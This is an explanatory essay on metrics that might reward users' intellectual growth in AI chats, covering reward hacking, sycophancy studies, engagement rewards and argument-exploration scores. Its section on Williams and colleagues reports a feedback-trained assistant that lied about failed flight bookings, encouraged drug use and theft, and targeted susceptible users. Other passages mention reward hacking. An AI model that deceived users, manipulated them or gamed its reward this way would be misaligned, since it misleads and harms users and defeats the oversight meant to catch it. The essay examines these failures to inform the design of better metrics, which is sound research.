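# Metrics for rewarding intellectual growth in conversations with AI assistants

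## What a growth metric would have to measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Developers first train these models on an enormous body of writing, then score their answers and adjust the models to produce answers that score well. Many of these scores largely reflect whether people liked an answer. A growth metric would measure whether the conversation improved the user's thinking, perhaps because she met a serious objection to her view or gave up a bad argument for it.

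### How an assistant learns from a score

The reward signal is the number that training tries to raise. It can come directly from people, as when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but training needs far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. In the standard procedure, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks, the reward model learns to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters will choose. Under the usual formula, a gap of zero means raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that they choose the higher-scoring one.

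The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards the kinds of answer that did well. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the assistant's habits of writing have moved, and β sets the price of moving. Without that second term the assistant could wander off into strange text that happens to score highly.

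Scores can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from mechanical checks. Elsewhere, developers also use a model judge, a language model that they ask to label or score a conversation. A growth metric would probably rely on model judges or on simulated users (language models that play the user), since nobody can interview a real person after each of millions of training conversations. Wang and colleagues warn that a model judge has its own blind spots, and the assistant learns to please the judge.

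### How a score comes apart from its target

Every reward signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting loss of information as compression. A single number has to represent everything that makes an answer good, so very different conversations can get the same score. For example, a user might write "you've changed my mind" because she followed the argument or because she wants to end the conversation.

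A few such errors would do little harm if nobody optimised for the score. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error which is rare in the original model can become common once outputs are selected for high scores, as they are in training. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the scorer's weakness. Suppose one answer in a hundred wrongly gets top marks. An answer picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of these. If you generate a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

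Raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for is reward hacking. In a well-known example, repeated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), an agent in a racing game spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a stark case in a language model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy scored surface features of the answers, so they could keep gaining proxy reward whether or not they were correct. Over roughly 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

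When the proxy is human approval, the typical hack is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Raters tend to like answers that affirm their views, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. A growth metric is appealing partly because it seems to counteract this. But it would still be a proxy, and so subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of the law, and the causal variant looks the most worrying here. People who often concede a point may well be unusually thoughtful, but it doesn't follow that coaxing concessions out of someone makes her thoughtful.

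It is an open question how bad this gets. Wang and colleagues call the eventual fall in true quality a structural guarantee, but the evidence they cite, curves that other researchers fitted to particular experiments, doesn't support so strong a claim. *Optimizing the Score* makes the more careful claim that one number can sometimes preserve the whole ranking a task needs. The damage depends on which errors the score contains and how strongly training exploits them.

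### Credence and belief revision

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Belief revision is a change in what they believe or in their credence, from a small adjustment to a full reversal.

Suppose a user believes, with 0.8 confidence, that a bypass planned for her town will cut traffic in the centre. The assistant offers the counter-argument that new roads attract new drivers, and her confidence falls to 0.5. This is a large adjustment, since she has gone from fairly confident to undecided. In a reversal, her confidence would fall below 0.5, say to 0.2, and she would think the road probably won't help.

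Her reasons can also change while her credence stays the same. She might start at 0.8 because of what a neighbour told her and finish at 0.8 because she has looked at traffic counts from similar towns. The philosopher Matthew Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, counts it as a change of mind when people acknowledge that they lacked the justification they thought they had. If she admits that the neighbour's word was poor grounds, she has changed her mind in this sense, but a score based only on credences would be zero.

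Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, defines a change of mind more narrowly, as a second judgement that corrects a fault in the first. A belief altered by a bump on the head would not count. The requirement of a first judgement complicates the use of ratings collected before and after a conversation. A person who has never thought about bypasses will still give a number if asked, so her later rating may reflect her first opinion on the subject rather than a change of mind.

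### Five things a score could observe

The possible scores differ in what they look at, and the bypass conversation comes out differently on each.

| Kind of score | What it observes | What it records for the move from 0.8 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether the user met or sought a counter-argument | Success, and the same success had she ended at 0.8 or 0.2 |
| Declaration | Whether the user says her view changed | Success if she says so; possibly nothing if she only sounds less sure |
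| Measured change | Her credence before and after | A change of 0.3 |
| Accuracy | Whether her credence moved towards the truth | A gain if the bypass fails to cut traffic, a loss if it works |
| Disposition | Whether she is more open-minded afterwards | Nothing yet; it takes a separate test, ideally on another topic |

Exposure is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to fake, because the assistant controls most of it. Even a weak objection in the last paragraph of a response counts. Scores based on which arguments a user chooses to hear, such as reflective user engagement (RUE), at least require the user to do something.

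A declaration is the user's own report that her view has changed. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, for example, posters award a mark called a delta to a reply that changed their view. Woodard gives two reasons to be cautious about such reports. Some are strategic, and her examples are nominees at the 2025 US confirmation hearings who dropped long-held positions just when they needed Senate votes. Others are sincere but wrong, since people often make up good reasons afterwards for a shift that had social or emotional causes. A chat user has less at stake than a nominee, but she may still say "fair enough" out of politeness.

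Measuring the change in a user's confidence detects shifts that she doesn't announce, but it doesn't identify their cause, so an invented statistic that moves her by 0.3 earns as much as a sound argument that does the same. Adding up changes over time also rewards going back and forth. A user who goes from 0.8 to 0.5, back to 0.8 and down to 0.5 again has accumulated 0.9 of movement for a net shift of 0.3. Woodard's *A Puzzle About Fickleness* asks why a single change of mind can seem admirable when constant changes look plainly irrational, and a running total would reward the constant changes most. Nautilus retells a story about a priest and an atheist who argue so well that each converts the other. The metric would count two complete reversals, even though, if one of the men was right at the start, there is still only one who is right at the end.

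Accuracy supplies the missing direction. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between a credence and the truth. But it may take years to learn the truth about the bypass, and many questions people bring to an assistant, such as whether to put family before friends, may have no agreed answer to score against. Good thinking also doesn't always bring someone closer to the truth. Shields allows that someone can move from a true belief she barely understands to a false one she understands far better, a change that would worsen her accuracy score.

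Disposition is closest to what most people would mean by growth. It includes intellectual humility, the disposition to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong. Two cases in Shields's article show that disposition can vary independently of every other item in the table. In the first, a scientist despises a rival school and never tries to understand it, but publicly concedes once its results have been replicated. She changes her mind on the evidence without being open-minded. In the second, which Shields takes from the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo, an agnostic comes to believe in God after honest inquiry. He would score very well on the day of his conversion, but he then becomes famous for his open-mindedness and grows so proud of it that he stops listening to critics.

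### Whether changing one's mind is good in itself

Shields thinks a change of mind deserves praise only if it responds to good evidence, not if the person is picking up and dropping views arbitrarily. But everyone ought to adjust to evidence, so it is puzzling that we praise people so warmly for doing it. One explanation is that correcting an error brings a person closer to the ideal thinker, who makes none, but Shields thinks this misses something.

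Shields starts from the fact that people are good at acting as if they cared about truth. A public relations expert, for example, offers arguments and evidence, but all of it serves the employer's interest. To find out whether someone is committed to the truth, we have to see what she will give up for it. A know-it-all who really does know it all might reason flawlessly because he loves being right. His conduct is perfect, but only because good reasoning happens to coincide with his own pleasure. Someone who changes her mind when doing so harms her job, friendships or pride gives up even the pleasure of having been right. Shields considers this the best evidence available that she cares about truth for its own sake, though he doesn't claim it is conclusive. He also concludes that an ideal thinker must have had at least one false belief or bad habit to correct, but a reader can reject that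 conclusion and still accept the rest of the argument.

The argument poses a problem for a growth metric because it depends on changing one's mind being unpleasant. Shields considers the objection that changing one's mind would prove little in a community that rewarded it. He replies that he knows of no such community, and that admitting error would still be painful if people praised all good intellectual conduct equally. But he concedes that in a world that consistently rewarded only changes of mind, the practice would no longer be the best evidence of anyone's commitment.

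The objection doesn't apply directly, because training rewards the assistant and not the user, but it could still apply indirectly. An assistant that earns reward whenever users concede has an incentive to make conceding pleasant, by complimenting users on their open-mindedness and assuring them that anyone would have thought the same. Conceding then becomes easier, and we learn less from it. Woodard notices a similar tension in ordinary intellectual life, where more people will change their minds if the social penalty is smaller, but each change will mean less. She adds that how much someone gives up to change their mind is an unreliable guide anyway, given what people sacrifice to join cults.

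Shields also imagines an "epistemic masochist", who enjoys being corrected and so makes obviously false claims. An assistant could accidentally produce something similar by asking questions that lead users to overstate their positions at the start. Measured change is largest when the opening view is extreme, so overstatement leaves more room for improvement later.

Changing one's mind still has some value as a sign of good belief-forming practices. Woodard calls it a proxy for them, in almost the same sense as the engineers use the word. Someone who has revised a judgement has usually spent more time on the question, seen more evidence or caught a mistake. But this tends to be true when nobody is trying to produce the revisions, and training would remove that condition.

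### The user who rightly keeps her view

Suppose the bypass conversation goes differently. The assistant argues as strongly as it can that new roads fill up with new drivers. The user already knows the argument. She also knows that the town will close the old main road to through traffic on the day the bypass opens, so she explains why that answers the objection and stays at 0.8.

It is hard to see what she should have done better. She gets full marks on an exposure score, but nothing on declaration, measured change, or any accuracy score that counts only movement. If the assistant were rewarded for measured change, it would have earned nothing for an excellent conversation, and could have earned something by leaving out the road closure or wearing her down.

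Philosophers disagree about how often a person in her position may stand firm. The dispute concerns epistemic peers, people roughly equal in ability and information who reach opposite conclusions. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* describes one camp that holds both peers must always revise in some way, and another that holds sometimes neither has to. Even the stricter camp doesn't object to someone standing firm when she can answer the objection in front of her, since its rule applies only to disagreements between peers. Shields praises changing one's mind, but he also admires the courage of keeping a well-supported view under threat. He thinks standing firm tells us less than changing one's mind does, because the person may be enjoying the role of lone free thinker.

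Woodard emphasises reconsideration, whether or not the view changes, and that seems the right target. She also recognises that a user can reaffirm a belief without scrutinising it. A user who dismisses the objection ends at 0.8, the same as one who considers it and keeps their view. To distinguish the two, a score would have to measure whether the user can state the objection fairly and say what is wrong with it. That is much harder to automate than subtracting one rating from another.

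### Whether any developer trains on such a score

No developer is known to train a deployed assistant on any of these five kinds of growth score. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) propose making critical thinking a separate reward, alongside others for the user's wellbeing. They tried a much simpler version, instructing DeepSeek V3.2 to protect the user's thinking skills and to ask questions rather than give long answers. The assistant did ask more questions in three toy examples, one of them about what to cook. They did not measure the effect on users, and they say the proposals still need testing.

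Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents that seven leading American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025 for keywords on about a dozen safety topics. Effects on users' cognition and mental health were distinctly underplayed. They found 10 papers on such effects among about 18,000 at the main AI research conferences in 2025. A keyword search can miss things, and they present the result as a baseline. They explain the neglect partly by commercial incentives, since an assistant that makes people work harder may look like a worse product.

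The reward signals that developers have described measure something closer to approval than to intellectual growth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025 after an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. OpenAI said it would respond by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which still doesn't measure growth. In a follow-up, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. However, public information is sparse and dates quickly. The company also said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it is "always experimenting with new signals", so a growth score could be in use somewhere without anyone outside knowing.

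## Rewards taken from users' reactions

Chat services can learn a lot about how users react without asking them. Server logs record how long a session lasted, how much the user typed and whether they asked for a different answer. Users can also rate an answer with stars or thumbs in one click. A growth metric would have to replace these signals or be used alongside them. They are hard to compete with because they cost almost nothing to collect and are closely related to what earns a company money.

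### How a reaction becomes a reward

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of how Chai Research tried to keep people chatting for longer and bring them back more often. The company's app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and used the logs to label which replies were engaging instead of paying people to judge them. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages. With K set to 2, in a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first eight are labelled engaging and the last two are not. The researchers also tried marking a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one, and using star ratings, which the app requested for 5 per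 cent of replies.

Irvine and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these labels and used it as a reward model. The chatbot, which they did not modify, wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

With live users, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 51 per cent longer than they were with the same chatbot and no reward model. One that predicted retries made them 21 per cent longer. In a month-long test with new users, predicting continuation lengthened conversations more (by 24 per cent, against 4 per cent for predicting retries), but predicting retries raised retention at day 30 more (by 25 per cent, against 12 per cent). So a different reward model did better on each measure of engagement. Top ratings were little use as a reward, since users gave four stars out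 of four 84 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicted four-star replies changed conversation length by 1.2 per cent, give or take 2.5. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes, since an extra second of delay cut it by 3 per cent.

A long conversation can mean that the chatbot is fascinating or infuriating. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested what else changes when a chatbot gives the replies most likely to get a certain reaction. They used 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot sent to the public in 2022 and early 2023 to train a classifier for each kind of reaction, then had each classifier choose among 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and a model labelled whether they were controversial or unfriendly.

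| Reaction used to choose replies | Crowdworkers' net preference over the ordinary chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replied with 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply was joyful and at least 5 words long | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

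Pang and colleagues suspect that the classifier for "user replied" favoured messages that provoke the user into answering again. Choosing messages for joy instead halved the share that were controversial, but the researchers acknowledge that this could also keep serious subjects out of the conversation. That is a problem if the assistant is meant to offer counter-arguments, because a good objection to someone's politics is controversial almost by definition and seldom produces joy.

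A more recent system plans several turns ahead. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, describe a method called SCOPE, which they tested with a reward equal to the total length of the user's replies over five turns. If L₁ is the length of her next reply, L₂ the length of the one after that, and so on, SCOPE looks for the answer with the highest expected value of

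L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + γ³L₄ + γ⁴L₅

where γ sets how much later replies count. Simulating all those futures by having a language model write them out would take minutes. SCOPE instead turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From old conversations it learns how such lists tend to change from turn to turn, and it searches through possible continuations in that form. With up to three seconds of planning, it made users' replies about 150 tokens longer over the five turns (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chen and colleagues justify the reward as a stand-in for engagement, and add that many providers charge by the token. The "user" in their tests was another language model, so nobody knows yet whether people would write more.

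Good teachers also plan ahead, since a question that annoys a student now may help them three turns later. SCOPE can use rewards other than reply length, and Chen and colleagues also ran it with a reward for avoiding harmful content. A developer could use a growth score as the reward instead. The planner would then search for whatever sequence of messages raised that score, including sequences the score's designers hadn't thought of.

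### What users approve of, and what it does to them

Experiments on sycophantic assistants suggest that people tend to approve of answers that make them surer of themselves. Thumbs and star ratings may therefore not be a safer basis for training than time spent, even though they record users' opinions.

Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to question their views, and a third with GPT-4o without added instructions. A control group talked about owning cats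 and dogs. Everyone rated their position on gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

In one study, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. A developer therefore couldn't correct for this preference by asking users whether the assistant had been fair. The study was still a preprint without peer review in January 2026, when Hedrih wrote about it.

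The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts separately from its validation. Some versions supplied facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Training a chatbot to stop validating users might therefore make them like it less while it still distorts their beliefs about as much.

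The disagreeable chatbot's results shouldn't be read as growth, since it had instructions to question whatever the participant believed, however good her reasons.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts instead of politics. They first collected 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. Eleven leading models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

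People who talked to the endorsing model ended up more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, where participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply, the effect on feeling in the right was larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. A warmer tone did not change this effect. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it, but it affected how right they felt just as much.

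These experiments have no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The 1.04-point gap is therefore between endorsing and disapproving replies, and we can't tell how much of it comes from flattery raising scores and how much from criticism lowering them. A growth metric would have the same problem, because measuring growth requires knowing what the user would have thought without the conversation.

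If an assistant would agree with whatever a user said, its agreement is no evidence, and a user's credence of 0.8 should stay at 0.8. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that responds affirmatively whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. But *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational reasoner can spiral into false confidence. The user offers a hunch, the assistant affirms it, and the user comes back with a bolder version. This requires the reasoner to take something in the replies as evidence. One-sided facts would be enough, since each of them may be true.

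UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts with matched content in different forms. The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but more when the user stated a belief. A growth metric that begins by asking the user how confident she is would have her state a belief, so the assistant probably shouldn't see her answer.

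None of these experiments trained a model on ratings, so they show only that ratings favour the sycophantic answer.

### Scoring by changing the user

Session length, star ratings and before-and-after credences all depend on the user's state of mind, which the assistant influences throughout the conversation. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by serving the user better or by turning the user into someone who gives higher scores.

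*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single fixed function that ordinary training uses to rate actions with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions. An action can change both the world and θ, and the same action can be rated differently under different values of θ. Defining the best behaviour therefore requires first deciding which version of the person should judge it.

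Their main example is a man called Bob. In his natural state he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further one scores +100. If every moment counts as Bob feels it at the time, the total after n steps is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

This is negative over one step, zero over two and positive over three or more. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does better by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, even though he would have objected at the start.

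Changing which version of Bob does the judging replaces one problem with another. If the final Bob evaluates everything, the system can be rewarded for manipulating him even in a single step, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human preferences resembles this case, since raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. If the initial Bob evaluates everything, he is safe from being converted, but only if he starts out in his natural state. If he already believed in conspiracies, the system would give him more of them and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it rules out growth. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient likes while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them after he would have started to question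 them.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that nobody should want, and the rest are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. The strictest allows the assistant to act only if every version of the person that could result would prefer the action to inaction. This rules out everything but inaction in Bob's case, and it would also forbid many good conversations about the bypass. If a user hates being contradicted, the assistant could not raise an objection, even if she would be glad of it an hour later.

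Shortening the system's planning horizon only partly helps. A system that plans one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change a user's mind, but it also can't learn to teach her a difficult idea over several steps. A short horizon also doesn't prevent bad influence that gets an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but reduces trust later, so a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

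For a growth metric, the formalism's most important limitation is that it can't distinguish corruption from education. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe desirable influence. They would be the same if Bob disliked statistics, an assistant made him sit through some lessons, and he was grateful for them afterwards. A growth reward deliberately rewards influence, which an approval reward does only by accident. The designers of a growth score therefore have to say which changes in the user are good, using a standard that the assistant can't shift by persuading the user. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

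### A small minority is enough

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when sensible users outnumber easily led ones. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios, and trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

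Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users asked about politics, the assistant learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, however extreme. Users tended to punish the assistant for reporting failed flight bookings, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that they might not want to travel. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they wanted it to.

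In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and left a minority who could be won over with validation. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

An invented example shows why a small minority doesn't get lost in the average. Suppose 98 per cent of users are steady and 2 per cent susceptible, and they give a thumbs-up at these rates:

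| | Steady users | Susceptible users |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 70% | 30% |
| Flattering answer | 40% | 90% |

An assistant that is candid with everyone earns 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.692. One that is candid with steady users and flatters susceptible ones earns 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704. Flattering everybody would earn only 0.41, so the steady majority prevents general flattery. It doesn't prevent targeted flattery, because steady users' ratings stay the same when the assistant flatters only susceptible users.

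The gain from targeting is the susceptible share multiplied by the 60-point difference in their ratings, so there is some gain as long as any susceptible users remain. Each steady user whom the assistant flatters by accident lowers the average, but with these figures targeting still produces a net gain if the assistant misjudges fewer than about 4 per cent of steady users. Targeting would also be hard to notice, because the approval rate rises by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a modest success, and someone who reads 20 conversations at random has a two-in-three chance of seeing no susceptible user.

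The same calculation applies to rewards other than approval. Suppose the assistant is rewarded when users say they have changed their minds. A sound argument gets 20 per cent of steady users and 30 per cent of susceptible ones to say so. Relentless pressure puts steady users off, so only 10 per cent of them say so, but 80 per cent of susceptible users do. The policy that earns the most reward is again to argue honestly with steady users, who are the majority, and wear down susceptible ones.

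Williams and colleagues found the manipulative behaviour difficult to remove. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced it but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using a model judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though in some cases the assistant learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

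The experiment is limited because the model was small, other language models played the users, and one of the four scenarios is, as the researchers concede, unrealistic. The susceptible users were also easy to spot, because the prompts that generated them asked for traits that implied gullibility. Real people don't give such obvious signs, although an assistant that remembers months of conversation with someone might still detect that they are susceptible.

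Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward answers that are bad for them. Later experiments on people by Rathje and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues found that preference in ordinary samples, and in Cheng's experiments the effects held across demographic groups and personality traits. If most people give higher ratings to answers that tell them they were right, an assistant can raise its ratings by flattering everyone and doesn't need to find a vulnerable 2 per cent of users. OpenAI's overly flattering update of April 2025 fits this simpler explanation, and nobody has shown that it singled out particular users.

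### Simulated users have unstable beliefs

Both SCOPE and the manipulation experiments relied on simulated users, and a growth metric could do the same. A simulated user's credence could be measured before and after a conversation, and the difference rewarded. For this to work, the simulated user's beliefs would have to change only when the assistant gave it a reason to change them.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, give grounds for doubt. They asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them a task, and asked again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. In another, models read long political texts, without anyone trying to persuade them, and then answered survey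 questions on political issues. Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted 27.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5's 13.5 per cent.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable responses to new information. To check, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted 83 to 90 per cent of the time on the ten questions they used, whether they removed 10 sentences or 200. The results for progressive texts varied more. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of the material has more influence than the specific facts about the topic, though they say the mechanism is still unclear.

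These results are about assistants, so applying them to simulated users is an inference. But simulated users are also language models, and they also accumulate text as a conversation goes on. If a simulated resident loses confidence in the bypass, the cause may be a good argument or just ten rounds of sceptical prose, which is easier to produce.

The choice of model would also affect the result. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in debate more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, so an assistant could look twice as good at changing minds when GPT-5 plays the user. A change in what a model says isn't clear evidence of a changed mind, because its choices may not change to match. When another model used factual information to persuade it, GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 per cent of the time, but its choices in related practical tasks changed only 43.3 per cent of the time.

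The developer could subtract the drift by running the same simulated user through a second conversation, measuring how far her credence moves, and rewarding only the movement in the original conversation that exceeds that amount. A chat about pets, like the one Rathje and colleagues gave their human control group, would probably remove too little, because the drift seems to come partly from the slant of the text. A better comparison would be a conversation of equal length and equally sceptical tone that contains no good arguments. The developer could instead train the reward model on belief changes recorded from real people. This would remove the simulated user from the measurement, but the assistant could still learn to exploit real users' weaknesses.

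## Scoring which arguments a user chooses to hear

A system can record which arguments a user asks to hear instead of trying to infer her beliefs. If she only requests arguments for her own side, she probably isn't testing her view very hard. In *Determination of Reflective User Engagement in Argumentative Dialogue Systems*, Aicher, Minker and Ultes (2021) turned this idea into a score from 0 to 1 called reflective user engagement (RUE). They intended it to capture critical thinking and open-mindedness, and proposed it as a source of reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gradually favours the ones that earn the most reward.

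### A debate arranged as a tree

Aicher and colleagues designed RUE for BEA, a dialogue system that presents only arguments from a fixed collection. The collection forms a tree with the claim under discussion at the top. The arguments that directly support or attack the claim are one level down, and each can have supporting and attacking arguments of its own. In the group's later user studies, the claim was that marriage is an outdated institution, and the tree held 72 arguments from the debating website idebate.org.

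The user hears one argument at a time. She can ask for another that supports or attacks it, or go back up the tree and try a different branch. In the 2021 paper's example, someone choosing a hotel hears that its service is very good and can ask for a reason to doubt it. In that version of the system, a user who leaves a branch early can't return to hear the rest.

The screen shows the user how many arguments are available, because the score counts any she doesn't hear as skipped on purpose. This is a strong assumption, since someone who stops because her bus has arrived gets the same score as someone who stops because she doesn't want to hear any more objections.

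### Rewarding users who hear both sides

The 2021 formula sorts the arguments at each level into pairs of one pro and one con, and calls any left over "single" arguments. The score for a level is

r = α × (p_heard / p_all) + 𝟙 × (1 − α) × (s_heard / s_all)

where p counts pairs and s counts single arguments. The weight α is above 0.5, so pairs count for more (it becomes 1 if a level has no single arguments and 0 if it has no pairs). The switch 𝟙 is 0 if the level has pairs but the user hasn't heard a complete one, and 1 otherwise.

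Suppose α is 0.6 and an argument has three supporting replies and two attacking ones, which make two pairs and one single argument. A user who hears all three supporting replies scores 0. If she hears one supporting and one attacking reply instead, she has heard half the pairs and scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The overall score is a weighted average of the levels:

RUE = Σ(ω_d × ω_n × r) / Σ(ω_d × ω_n)

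The weight ω_d rises with depth, because deeper arguments are more specific, and ω_n is the level's share of all the arguments. These weights can produce odd scores. In a tree with one pair of arguments directly under the main claim and a second pair under one of those two arguments, the levels are equally large, but the depth weights are 1/3 for the upper level and 2/3 for the lower. A user who hears the upper pair and stops scores 1/3. Another user who hears one upper argument and both replies to it scores 2/3, although she never hears the rival upper argument.

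A user has to hear everything in the tree to score 1. Aicher and colleagues drew an analogy with research on websites, where a long visit to a short page counts as a sign of interest. As a reward, the 2021 score would therefore favour long conversations, much as Chai Research's continuation score did, but it would also require the user to hear both sides.

### Rewarding users who hear the other side

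The 2021 formula doesn't include the user's own opinion, so it can't distinguish users who hear only their own side from those who hear only the opposing side. In *Fostering User Engagement in the Critical Reflection of Arguments*, Weber, Aicher and colleagues (2023) revised it to give more credit for hearing the opposing side, which they regard as the stronger sign of critical reflection.

Their version uses two numbers. The user's stance, e, runs from 0 if she rejects the main claim to 1 if she accepts it. BEA estimates it from her clicks on "Agree" and "Disagree" buttons, and treats her as neutral if she gives no feedback. Her focus, F, runs from −1 if she has heard only arguments against the main claim to 1 if she has heard only arguments for it. To find F, BEA looks at each argument that has replies, subtracts the con replies she has heard from the pro replies, and divides by the total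 she has heard. It then averages these results with weights for depth and size similar to those of 2021. The score is

RUE = 1 − |e − (1 − (F + 1)/2)|

The formula is simpler than it looks. (F + 1)/2 is the weighted share of her listening that went to arguments for the claim, so 1 minus that is the share that went to arguments against it. If we call the second share c,

RUE = 1 − |e − c|

A user gets full marks when the share of opposing arguments she hears matches the strength of her support. The bypass user's support starts at 0.8, so 80 per cent of the arguments she hears should be against the bypass.

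In the paper's worked example, a user who completely rejects the claim (e = 0) has heard mostly arguments in its favour. Three arguments in the tree have replies. Her focus is 1 on the first two and 0.33 on the third, which is what two pro replies and one con reply would give. Multiplying the depth and size weights together gives the three arguments overall weights of about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.50, so

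F ≈ (0.03 + 0.13 + 0.33 × 0.50) / 0.66 ≈ 0.49

RUE = 1 − |0 − (1 − 1.49/2)| ≈ 0.745

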